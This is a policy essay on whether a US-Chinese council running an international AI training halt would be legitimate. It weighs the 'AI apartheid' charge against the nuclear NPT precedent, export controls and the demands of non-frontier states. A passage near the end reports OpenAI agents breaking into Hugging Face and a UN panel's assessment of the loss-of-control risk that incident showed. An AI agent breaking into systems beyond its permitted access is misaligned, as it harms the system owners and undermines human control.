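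Ghassim and colleagues found that people widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and giving control over its decisions to organs that would represent each country's citizens more directly. The current UN was often not the most popular option, according to LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states*. In a later article, *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024), Ghassim writes that other scholars have also consistently found substantial public support for making international organisations more democratic.

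These results suggest that many people would prefer a halt run by a more representative body than two governments. But preferences in the UN experiment also depended on whether a reform would give a person's own country more or less influence. Three of the six countries have permanent seats on the Security Council. Americans and Chinese might like a council of their two governments better than Argentines and Indians would, and there may be no rule that people everywhere would accept.

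Conjoint results are also easy to mistake for votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose between proposed bodies to run a halt. Each body is run either by the United States and China alone or by a vote of the whole world, and it either shares AI medicines or does not. Sixty per cent of people choose the body that shares medicines, and if both or neither do, they choose the one run by the two powers. The other 40% care first about the decision rule and want a world vote. If researchers show everyone random pairs, people will choose a body with a world vote 52.5% of the times it appears, and a body run by the two powers 47.5% of the times it appears. The world vote looks more popular, although 60% of people would reject it if the decision rule were the only difference. The 40% have more effect on the average because they care more about the decision rule.

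In another survey experiment, in four countries, people's confidence in the UN Security Council, the UN climate body and the International Monetary Fund was affected both by what they were told about how each organisation makes decisions and by what they were told it achieves. A US-Chinese council might therefore win acceptance by running a halt well. But if a halt succeeds, the disaster it was meant to prevent never happens, and people can see only the cures and growth they have missed. Because the council could not easily demonstrate its results, it may depend more than most organisations on a procedure that people accept.

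In experiments with nationally representative samples in Brazil, Germany and the United States, telling people what others thought of an international organisation changed their own views of it. The effect was especially strong when the others' opinion was negative and nearly unanimous. A council that most people in a country already distrusted might therefore struggle to win over the rest.

None of these experiments asked about an AI halt, and all of them measured opinions rather than compliance. For exclusion to weaken a halt, public resentment would also have to change what governments do, and public opinion does not always do that. Polls commissioned by the campaign for the prohibition treaty have found that majorities in several NATO countries favour joining it, but no NATO government has joined. Similarly, a government that values its alliance with Washington might keep to a US-Chinese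 halt even if its people wanted a vote.

Acceptance probably matters most for help that is hard to compel. A government can order companies to register their chips, but inspectors also need engineers to report hidden ones and officials to follow up on the reports. People who think the halt serves only the two frontier states may be less willing to take the risks of doing so. Surveys can't settle whether they would be right to withhold their help, because that is a question about legitimacy.

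## The charge of AI apartheid

In the 1990s, critics of the rules on nuclear weapons called them "nuclear apartheid" because five countries could legally keep the bomb while almost every other country had to renounce it. People who think an AI halt serves only the two frontier states, the United States and China, might call it "AI apartheid" if it let those two go on building, or let only them decide when building could resume. Some versions of a halt would deserve this criticism much more than others.

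### Singh and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. That autumn, Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended them in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). The phrase "nuclear apartheid" had already appeared that year in the Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud*, which used it about American sanctions on Pakistan on 20 February, and in *How Asian tests reveal 'nuclear apartheid'* (Palat, 1998), published in a New Zealand newspaper on 3 June.

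Singh's main target was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which divides its parties into two classes. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that deadline, China by little more than two years. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of how responsibly it behaved.

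The five must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries get them. All other parties must do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear activities. The treaty does not require these inspections of the five. In return, Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

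If the five had disarmed, the two classes would have disappeared. But Article VI sets no deadline and no penalty. Singh pointed out that the International Court of Justice had nonetheless unanimously found, in 1996, a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations. The other parties once had some leverage, because the treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority could choose how long to extend it. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, which in Singh's view legitimised the existing arsenals "in perpetuity". Changing the 1967 date would take an amendment, which each of the five can block.

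Singh, however, used the word "apartheid" for a wider division, between countries with "differentiated standards of national security". By his count, nuclear-armed partners protected nearly everyone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, as well as the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Germany and Japan were therefore on the privileged side of Singh's division, even though they belonged to the treaty's lower class. AI could produce a similar division if a frontier state let its allies use models that it denied to everyone else.

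India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nearly all other states, including most of those in Africa, Asia and Latin America, accepted non-nuclear status.

Some South Asians rejected Singh's argument. An article in Himal Southasian treated the fight against "nuclear apartheid" as an excuse by "the bomb's apologists", and argued that India was already safer before the tests than it had been a decade earlier. Singh said India wanted either disarmament or equal security for everyone. But under the heading "Join the Club", he also declared India a nuclear-weapon state and said this status was not for others to grant. This left the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states in place, with India now on the nuclear side.

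### Who has applied such words to AI

The phrase "AI apartheid" is rare in serious writing about relations between states. *Garifullin's Manifesto Against AI Apartheid*, a post on a Russian blog that was online by October 2026, uses it for a division of people into "the Select and the Proto-Idiots". The complaint is about what AI may do to individuals, not about countries.

Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, draws the clearest link to the nuclear argument. In *Ayes to AI, but with eyes open* (16 December 2023), he described India's emphasis on the Global South as "a bid to avoid 'AI Colonialism'". He called this a lesson from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he accused of "excluding the Global South and promoting 'nuclear apartheid'". The charge of exclusion is wrong, since most developing countries are parties to the treaty. They object to their status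 under it as non-nuclear-weapon states.

Writers on AI use "colonialism" more readily than "apartheid". *How AI bias is impacting the Global South* (2024), published on 13 December by The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, had "techno-colonialism" in its headline. The newspaper's editorial *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), published on 23 February, was about a declaration that 86 countries had endorsed at a summit in India. In July 2026, two civil-society networks said that the course of AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" in a statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation.

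Governments have been a little more restrained. Pakistan told the UN in September 2025 that "AI must not become a tool of coercion" (Dawn, *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, 2025). President Lula said in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that "when few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination" (Government of Brazil, 2026). In July, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, said more mildly in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone".

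These speakers were complaining about biased models, foreign ownership, military use or dependence on other countries' technology. None was talking about a halt, and many of them want more AI at home. Their remarks are therefore better evidence that many governments and activists would object to a ban that two countries controlled than that the Global South would oppose any ban on frontier training, for which they are poor evidence.

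### American controls on chips and models

The United States decided which countries could buy its best computers long before anyone proposed an AI halt. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts that by 1987 Reagan administration officials had argued for years over whether to let India buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered machine.

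In its last days, in January 2025, Joe Biden's administration replaced such case-by-case judgements with a global system. Its AI Diffusion rule put every country into one of three tiers and covered both advanced chips and model weights, the numbers that hold what a trained model has learned (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Capital Brief counted more than 120 countries in the middle tier. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, gives the limits on chips.

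| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan | Essentially unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, or twice that for a government that aligned its export controls with Washington's |
| 3 | Countries that Washington regards as adversaries, including China and Russia | Largely blocked |

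Fifty thousand H100-equivalents is about 0.3% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The American government's stated aim, quoted in The Diplomat, was to let the middle tier develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Companies there could apply for separate quotas, but the government set these at about a year behind the largest clusters and barred the companies that received them from training frontier models. Cloud companies also could not let these customers train such models on chips rented abroad. The Diplomat called the result a "two-tiered world order". Hmaidi and Chang, analysts at a German institute that studies China, said the tiers stood for "the good, the bad and those forced to choose sides".

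The rule had little time to affect anyone, because officials rescinded it in May 2025, the month it was due to come into force. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had reported on 8 May that the new administration meant to repeal it before it took effect on 15 May. But rescinding it did not give other countries a right to chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that both administrations treated chips as a prize "to be either restricted or used as a bargaining chip", and that suppliers could not plan around such inconsistent policies.

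In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted the use of finished models. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that an export-control directive required it to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone who was not a US person. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion piece from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World. Officials gave no detailed written reasons but presented oral evidence that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards fairly easily. Anthropic could not quickly tell which customers could keep access, so it switched both models off for everyone. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

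The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it bears on a halt. TRT World concluded that for "have-not countries" some capabilities may stay out of reach "even to paying customers". Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would stop training but not use. Under such a halt, a country without its own models would depend for years on foreign ones, which another government could order a company to withdraw overnight. Models that people have already downloaded, such as DeepSeek-R1, do not carry this risk.

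### A Non-Proliferation Treaty in reverse

In mid-2025 Sundeep Waslekar, head of the international think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed in *India's AI Gambit* that India answer the frontier states by rallying the Global South behind worldwide limits on AI computation. The limits would be 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for training a model and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for inference, which means running it. They would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. The plan also includes an international AI laboratory and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. It is Waslekar's own proposal, not Indian government policy.

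Waslekar calls his proposed cap "an inverse Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty". The nuclear treaty let the leading countries keep their weapons and stopped the others from catching up. His cap would stop only those at the front, which he expects to be a few large companies, mostly American and Chinese. India's language models used about a hundred-thousandth of the proposed limit, so India would have plenty of room to grow.

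The cap leaves this much room because it would stop very little. The Diplomat put the largest training runs of early 2025 at about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of Waslekar's limit of 10<sup>28</sup>. If a country in the middle tier of the Diffusion rule had used its whole quota of 50,000 chips for one training run, with each chip performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, it would have reached 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the MIRI-linked drafts, in about 14 hours. It would have needed 16 years to reach Waslekar's limit.

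Better training methods would weaken the cap further. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run at the limit in ten years could produce a model as capable as one trained with about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP today. People who fear superintelligence would therefore have little reason to consider the cap a halt.

A stricter limit would affect India much more. By Waslekar's figures, India's models took around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, so under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Indian laboratory would need American and Chinese permission to train another model that size. Singh would probably have called that requirement a form of apartheid.

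Waslekar's plan also leaves open who would vote at the five-year reviews. A limit that applies to everyone would still give a few governments special power if they alone could change it.

### Four tests

Calling a halt "apartheid" combines at least four complaints, which do not always apply together:

1. Two legal classes: some states may do what others may not, or have formal powers that others lack.
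2. Permanence: a state in the lower class has no realistic way out of it.
3. Past capability: a state's class depends on what it had built by some date, whatever it has done since.
4. No vote: the states in the lower class have no say in the rules or in when they end.

The table applies these tests to the two existing measures and to three kinds of halt.

| Arrangement | Two classes? | Permanent? | Based on past capability? | No vote for the lower class? |
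|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | In practice | Yes | Partly true |
| Diffusion rule | Three | No | No, mainly on alliances | True |
| Halt that binds all alike, with votes for all | No | – | No | – |
| Halt that exempts frontier states | Yes | Unless the exemption ends | Yes | Probably true |
| Halt that only frontier states may lift | In voting | If the treaty names them | Yes | True for lifting |

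The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its non-nuclear parties more voting power than its critics suggest. These parties far outnumber the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, and a majority of all the parties could have refused to extend it indefinitely in 1995. But they could not amend the treaty without the agreement of the five. India had no vote in 1995 because it had not joined.

The Diffusion rule gave other countries no vote, and Washington could move a country to another tier at any time. A middle-tier government could double its quota by copying American export controls, so the rule rewarded loyalty. The caps also had a security purpose, since traders in Malaysia and Singapore had allegedly passed chips on to China, as Chatham House notes, but that does not explain why Kenya got the same cap as Singapore.

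#### A halt that binds everyone

A halt that bars everyone from training models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and gives every state a vote passes all four tests on paper. India had asked for something similar in nuclear policy. Singh lists its calls in 1954 for an end to nuclear testing, in 1965 for a non-discriminatory treaty and in 1988 for a phased programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons. A state that rejected an equal AI halt could not consistently use Singh's argument unless it objected to how the halt worked in practice.

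It might well have such an objection, because equal rules can affect unequal countries differently. *Silicon Borders* reports the philosopher Aaron James's argument that strict patent and copyright protection is fair between rich countries, which all own inventions, but unfair to poor ones, which mostly pay for other people's. Similarly, if everyone stopped training today, the United States and China would keep the strongest existing models and most of the chips, while Brazil would lose the chance to build its own. The halt's start date could then divide countries as 1 January 1967 does in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before that date.

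Miotti's draft would avoid part of this problem by making everyone give up models above the limit, but hospitals and companies everywhere would then lose tools they already use. Guaranteeing access to existing models would be a milder remedy. Either way, the inequality would come from who had built what before the halt, and giving every state a vote would not remove it.

#### A halt that exempts frontier states

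A halt could let the United States and China continue frontier research under joint supervision while everyone else had to stop. This version would most resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would give countries like Malawi less security. A non-nuclear state gets some security from the treaty because its neighbours have promised not to build the bomb. Malawi would get little from this halt because its neighbours are not about to build superintelligence, and the two countries most likely to build it could continue.

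*Silicon Borders* discusses, in connection with export controls, the argument that a country a few years ahead of its rivals has a "cushion" that lets it spend time on safety without losing its lead. The exemption's defenders might use this argument, and it is a serious one in a race. But a halt that included the frontier states would give everyone that time, so it doesn't justify exempting them. The defenders would have to show that some safety research needs models above the limit, and that the frontier states could do this research without causing the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent.

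If they could show this, the exemption would need an end date. A promise to give it up after negotiations "in good faith" would repeat Article VI, which has not led to disarmament in more than fifty years.

#### A halt that only frontier states may lift

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limit for everyone, so that article gives no grounds for the charge of AI apartheid. But the voting rules create two classes of parties, because only the United States and China have a say in lifting the halt. If they raised the limit, every party could legally train larger models, but only a few would be able to.

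Inspections could have the same effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas most inspections under a halt should take place in the United States and China, where most of the chips are. But either country could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, and Brazil could not, so the burden might shift back to countries with fewer chips.

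If the treaty named the frontier states, a country that caught up during the halt would stay outside the council, as India stayed outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states after its 1974 test. Adding states as they became capable would avoid this but reward them for building advanced AI, so a rule based on conduct might do better. For example, any state that had accepted inspections and kept to the limits for five years could get a vote on lifting the halt, and a state that broke the limits could lose its vote. Frontier states would probably resist, because most of the new voters would be countries that could not have broken the limits anyway.

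### Whether the racial comparison is fair

South African apartheid was a system of racial rule over people's whole lives. The Wits University opinion article *Could AI create a new form of inequality in South Africa?* (2026) describes it as separating people by law and also shaping who was "seen, heard and recognised as fully human". A 1973 UN convention made apartheid a crime and defined it as inhuman acts committed by one racial group to dominate another. A South African in the lower racial class could not leave it by changing policy or signing an agreement. Comparing an export quota to apartheid exaggerates the quota's severity and may belittle what black South Africans suffered.

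The divisions also don't follow race closely. The five nuclear-weapon states include China but not Germany, Italy or Sweden. The Diffusion rule gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan better access than Portugal, a member of both NATO and the EU, as Responsible Statecraft pointed out. Poland and Israel were also in the middle tier, and officials in both countries protested. Poland's digital minister called the policy "incomprehensible", according to The Himalaya Times.

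But the pattern is not random. An essay from Brookings notes that none of the 18 favoured allies was African, and the regions Singh listed as unprotected were Africa and southern Asia. A rule can disadvantage most of the world's black and brown people even if nobody wrote it with race in mind, and a critic can say so without claiming that its drafters meant to create a racial order.

Part of the comparison holds even without race. Black South Africans had to obey laws they could not vote on, and people in non-frontier states would be in a somewhat similar position if two foreign governments decided when the danger resumed. "Hierarchy without consent" would describe their position more accurately than "apartheid".

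### Whether a ban protects the weakest most

Defenders of a halt can also reply that poor countries may gain the most from it. The Brookings essay describes African countries as particularly vulnerable to harm from AI and ill-equipped to enforce safeguards against threats such as AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks. If advanced AI made such attacks easier, a country with few laboratories and hospitals would probably cope worse than the United States. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, also says that "the countries most exposed to AI's consequences" have had the least say in its governance.

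These countries would also give up less at first, because the companies that would have to stop are mostly American and Chinese. One Nvidia A100 chip cost 75% of annual GDP per person in Kenya, according to figures in the Brookings essay. In a survey of data scientists on an African platform, 1% had AI chips on their own premises and 95% worked on ordinary laptops or with free online tools. Few of them could have come near 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

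This does not fully answer the critics, because people can reasonably object to losing an option they can't yet use. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, six years before its first nuclear test. The reply also depends on how large the danger is. In the earlier example with invented numbers, people outside the frontier states gained from keeping the halt if the risk of catastrophe was 5%, but lost if it was 1%. Someone in Nairobi who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the halt as just another foreign rule that stops their country from catching up.

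If the danger is real, the argument gives poor countries a good reason to want the ban, but it doesn't justify denying them a vote on ending it.

The dispute could also affect whether a halt holds. DeepSeek trained its leading model with just over 2,000 chips, according to The Diplomat. Inspectors would therefore have to look for fairly small clusters in many countries, and they would need help from governments that might see themselves as second-class members. Singh said that India's tests "violated no international treaty obligations". That was true because India had refused to join the treaties that would have forbidden them. A government that stayed out of an AI halt could likewise say that its first large training run violated no treaty.

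## What states without frontier AI can demand

The United States and China would need other governments to register chips, admit inspectors and report hidden clusters, so those governments could set conditions before joining a halt. They could ask for as much as an equal vote on everything, but much less might be enough to make the arrangement legitimate.

### A standard weaker than world democracy

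In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject three simpler tests of legitimacy before proposing their own. The first is the consent of states, but many governments abuse their own people and cannot pass on a legitimacy they lack, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The second, the consent of democratic states, is better, but a weak democracy often cannot realistically refuse to join, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners whom their decisions harm. The third, world democracy, would include those foreigners, but there is no worldwide public that regularly debates common questions and could control an international body.

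Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a legitimate body needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. They add three tests, which a council running a halt could pass or fail:

1. Minimal moral acceptability: the body must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. A council that starved a country into signing would fail. So, it seems, would one that knowingly exposed billions of people to a serious risk of death for the sake of faster growth.
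2. Comparative benefit: the body must provide something people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of changing over.
3. Institutional integrity: what the body does must roughly match what it says it does, and its procedures must not predictably defeat its own goals. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own territory. If either used that power to hide a forbidden project, the council would fail this test.

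A body can be legitimate without fully passing all three tests if the alternative is bad enough and the body has the means and the will to improve. This helps justify a US-Chinese council at the start of a halt, when the realistic alternative may be a race. It does much less to justify the two governments lifting the halt on their own, because by then they could ask others to approve the decision first.

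Outsiders cannot apply these tests without information. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably suspect a seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. If a body keeps withholding the information outsiders need to judge it, they should presume it illegitimate. A legitimate body must also let outsiders challenge whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. A council of two would likewise answer mainly to its own members.

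Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not require everyone affected to take part. Independent organisations would gather and interpret information, and national legislatures would impose penalties. This could work for a trade body, because people can expose and correct its mistakes. But if a council lifted a halt and that led to extinction, nobody would be left to hold the council to account, so for that decision states without frontier AI have reason to demand more than the standard requires.

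### Nine demands, from least to most

The table ranks what a non-frontier state could ask for by how much power it would take from the frontier states.

| Demand | Main argument for it | Cost in speed or secrecy | Could a frontier state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody can judge the halt without it | Some secrets | Yes, if it can hold back dangerous details |
| Public reasons | Power over people needs a justification they can examine | Weeks, or none in an emergency | Yes |
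| A hearing | The decision affects everyone | Weeks | Yes, because it binds nobody |
| Independent scientific review | Interested parties should not be sole judges of the risk | Months, and access to secrets | Yes, as advice |
| Expiry dates | Consent should be continuing | New talks every few years | Reluctantly |
| Compensation and access | People who bear risks and costs should share the gains | Little delay, but some forms spread technology | Yes, in limited forms |
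| Consent to one's own obligations | Sovereign equality | Slower and patchier coverage | The law already requires it |
| A collective veto on lifting | Everyone is exposed to an irreversible danger | Months or years | Perhaps |
| An equal vote on everything | Equal status | Delay even in emergencies | Almost certainly not |

Sharing information reveals fewer secrets if different people receive different amounts of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion in which AI policy specialists suggested separating what AI companies should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. Under a halt, every party could see how many chips each country had declared and how many inspections had found problems, while only cleared inspectors saw the details of a model.

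To get decision-makers to give their reasons publicly, Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a procedure from domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before it decides. The draft by Scher and colleagues obliges the United States and China to explain amendments to the other parties. If an explanation came after the decision was final, it would be too late for anyone to contest the decision. In an emergency, the council could act first and explain within days.

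A hearing can become a formality, so governments should also ask for a written answer to their main objections. They need not ask for every negotiation to be public. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that negotiators take more aggressive positions in public, which makes talks more likely to break down.

Governments that fear AI could ask for the frontier states' special voting powers to expire, say after five years, while the limits on training stay in place. They should not ask for the halt itself to expire, because failed talks would then end it. The voting powers would lapse unless the other parties renewed them, which is one way to make those parties' consent ongoing. Frontier states would dislike having to bargain for these powers again, but they would give up less at the outset than if they had to share them immediately.

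A state's right to consent to its own obligations ranks high because the state can use it to stay out of a halt altogether, although international law already grants this right. That consent may not be very free in practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that states will join a non-proliferation regime to keep their access to advanced chips, whether or not they agreed with the regime at first.

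States without frontier AI could hold a veto on lifting the halt collectively, rather than one each. Suppose the frontier states could raise the limit unless governments representing more than a third of the people outside the United States and China objected. About 6.5 billion people live outside the two countries, so objectors would need to represent about 2.2 billion. India, with 23% of that population, could not block the decision alone, nor could any number of tiny states, but several large countries together could. They might do so to extract payments, or because their governments feared losing power, and the halt could then outlast the danger. A weaker version would let objecting governments delay lifting for two years, which would give them time to examine the evidence and assure the frontier states that they could eventually lift the halt.

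An equal vote is the hardest demand both to win and to defend. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view, laws made by equal votes are illegitimate if the voters' stakes are unequal. A system based on consent avoids this problem because states may choose whether to enter an agreement. But that choice doesn't protect a state from a danger that other states create, so consent is a better answer to the demand for equal votes on every rule than to the demand for a veto on lifting the halt.

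### What governments and civil society asked for in 2026

Most demands in 2026 were for a share in AI and its governance in general. In New Delhi in February, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to UN India (2026). He asked for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100 chip, the whole fund would buy about 96,000 chips, or 0.6% of the world's stock, leaving nothing for buildings or electricity.

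In July the South Centre told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that talks on governing AI would be legitimate only if the Global South had an "equal voice" in them. Most of the seven priorities it listed concern development, including money for infrastructure, mandatory sharing of technology and national control over training data. The last is for developing countries to take a substantive part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. A halt would need similar participation, since whoever designs the safety tests has great influence over when development resumes.

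Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made broader demands in a joint statement. According to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), they want a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries and "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle under which richer countries take on more. They also want AI innovation to follow the precautionary principle, and they called for a moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. A company could obey that moratorium while training a superintelligence, because it would ban only particular products. Still, groups that accept precaution and moratoriums in principle might support a halt if they had some control over it.

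The proposal closest to a bargain over a halt came from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding duties only for extreme risks, meaning loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The duties would apply to systems that were trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Countries would otherwise regulate AI as they liked. Stauffacher modeled the proposal on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra rules for the few banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system.

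He argues that most countries will reject such duties if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", so a single agreement should include both the duties and a promise of access to AI. The access must be "real, funded, and early", because many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument is stronger for a halt at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because that limit is at least a hundred times lower and would stop many more countries from training their own models.

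### What the UN bodies can decide

The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member, but it has no power to start or lift a halt. The United Nations says that 163 countries sent delegations to the first session, on 6 and 7 July, and that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". Its two chairs end each session with a summary that no government has to accept. This format lets governments speak without having to defend a negotiating position.

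The other new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and requires all members to disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel is to write "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports that assess existing research. The resolution does not let the Panel order a company to hand over evidence, and it limits both bodies to non-military AI. A halt would have to cover military AI, because otherwise either frontier state could continue development in a military laboratory.

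The Panel can work quickly enough to inform a decision on lifting a halt. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Panel published its assessment about two months later, on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding that stopping the agents was no assurance that people could reliably control more capable ones. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

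That refusal matters because someone has to carry the burden of proof. In its July report, the Panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Objectors who had to prove that lifting the halt was dangerous would therefore usually fail until the danger was obvious. If the frontier states had to show that lifting it was safe, the Panel's present view would keep the halt in place. The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in July that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Non-frontier states could therefore gain more from a rule that puts the burden of proof on frontier states than from a few extra seats.

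Stauffacher wants the Panel to review, on a fixed schedule, the threshold for binding duties. That would change its role considerably, since according to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs made no policy recommendations in July because they argued that recommendations would politicise its work. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. If the Panel's finding could end a halt, every government would have a strong reason to fight over who sat on it. It would be safer for the Panel to publish its judgement of the evidence and for governments to decide how much risk to accept.

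The Panel and the Dialogue could still change. The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and before then its new chairs must seek agreement among governments on priorities for governing AI. Its results will feed into a UN review in September 2027, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". A group of states seeking a say in a future halt could use these talks to pursue agreement on the first four demands in the table, which need no voting rule.

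### Development or a say over the danger

A government can ask for help using AI for its country's development, or for power over decisions about the dangers of AI, but getting one does not bring the other. Malawi could receive computers and training and still have no say in whether two other countries resume frontier development. A share in a veto would give it a say in that decision, but would not by itself fix its shortage of doctors.

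Many governments put development first. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. This is weaker evidence that governments are indifferent to danger than it looks, because the General Assembly had told the Dialogue to help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides, which gave governments reason to write about development. Submissions also closed in April, before the Hugging Face incident.

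The order of priorities matters because both kinds of demand use up the same limited willingness to make concessions. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the US government valued a halt at 60 and a race at 40, and sharing decisions with China reduced the halt's value to 55. It would therefore accept further terms that lowered this value by up to 15. Suppose information, reasons, hearings and scientific review together lower it by 3, a generous access programme by 5 and a collective veto on lifting the halt by 9. The full package would lower it by 17, so the United States would reject it, although it would accept any two of the three parts. If the other states settled for a power to delay lifting the halt, which lowered the value by 5 instead of 9, the whole package would lower it by 13 and the United States could accept it.

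A frontier state could also divide the other governments. Access goes to particular countries, while a veto on lifting the halt protects every country, including those that did nothing to obtain it. Each government therefore has a reason to bargain for its own data centre and hope that others insist on the veto. A frontier state could avoid the veto by making such deals with enough governments, one at a time. This would be harder if they negotiated as a bloc, as developing countries already do at the UN.

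A poor country that thinks the danger is small may still be right to choose access, since its people are dying now of diseases that better medicine could treat. But a government that wants both access and a say over lifting the halt should secure the say first, because it can still renegotiate access during the halt.

### Whether sharing AI spreads the danger

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that frontier states could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and money. The paper notes that a safety agreement could offer any of these to countries that joined. It also warns that sharing can put dangerous capabilities in more hands, or bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders to make racing worthwhile.

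A halt makes the objection stronger, because chips given for medical research can also train a forbidden model. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the Diffusion rule's quota, the 96,000 chips that the Global Fund could buy would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours. If they were divided among 100 countries, each country's 960 chips could still reach the limit in a month.

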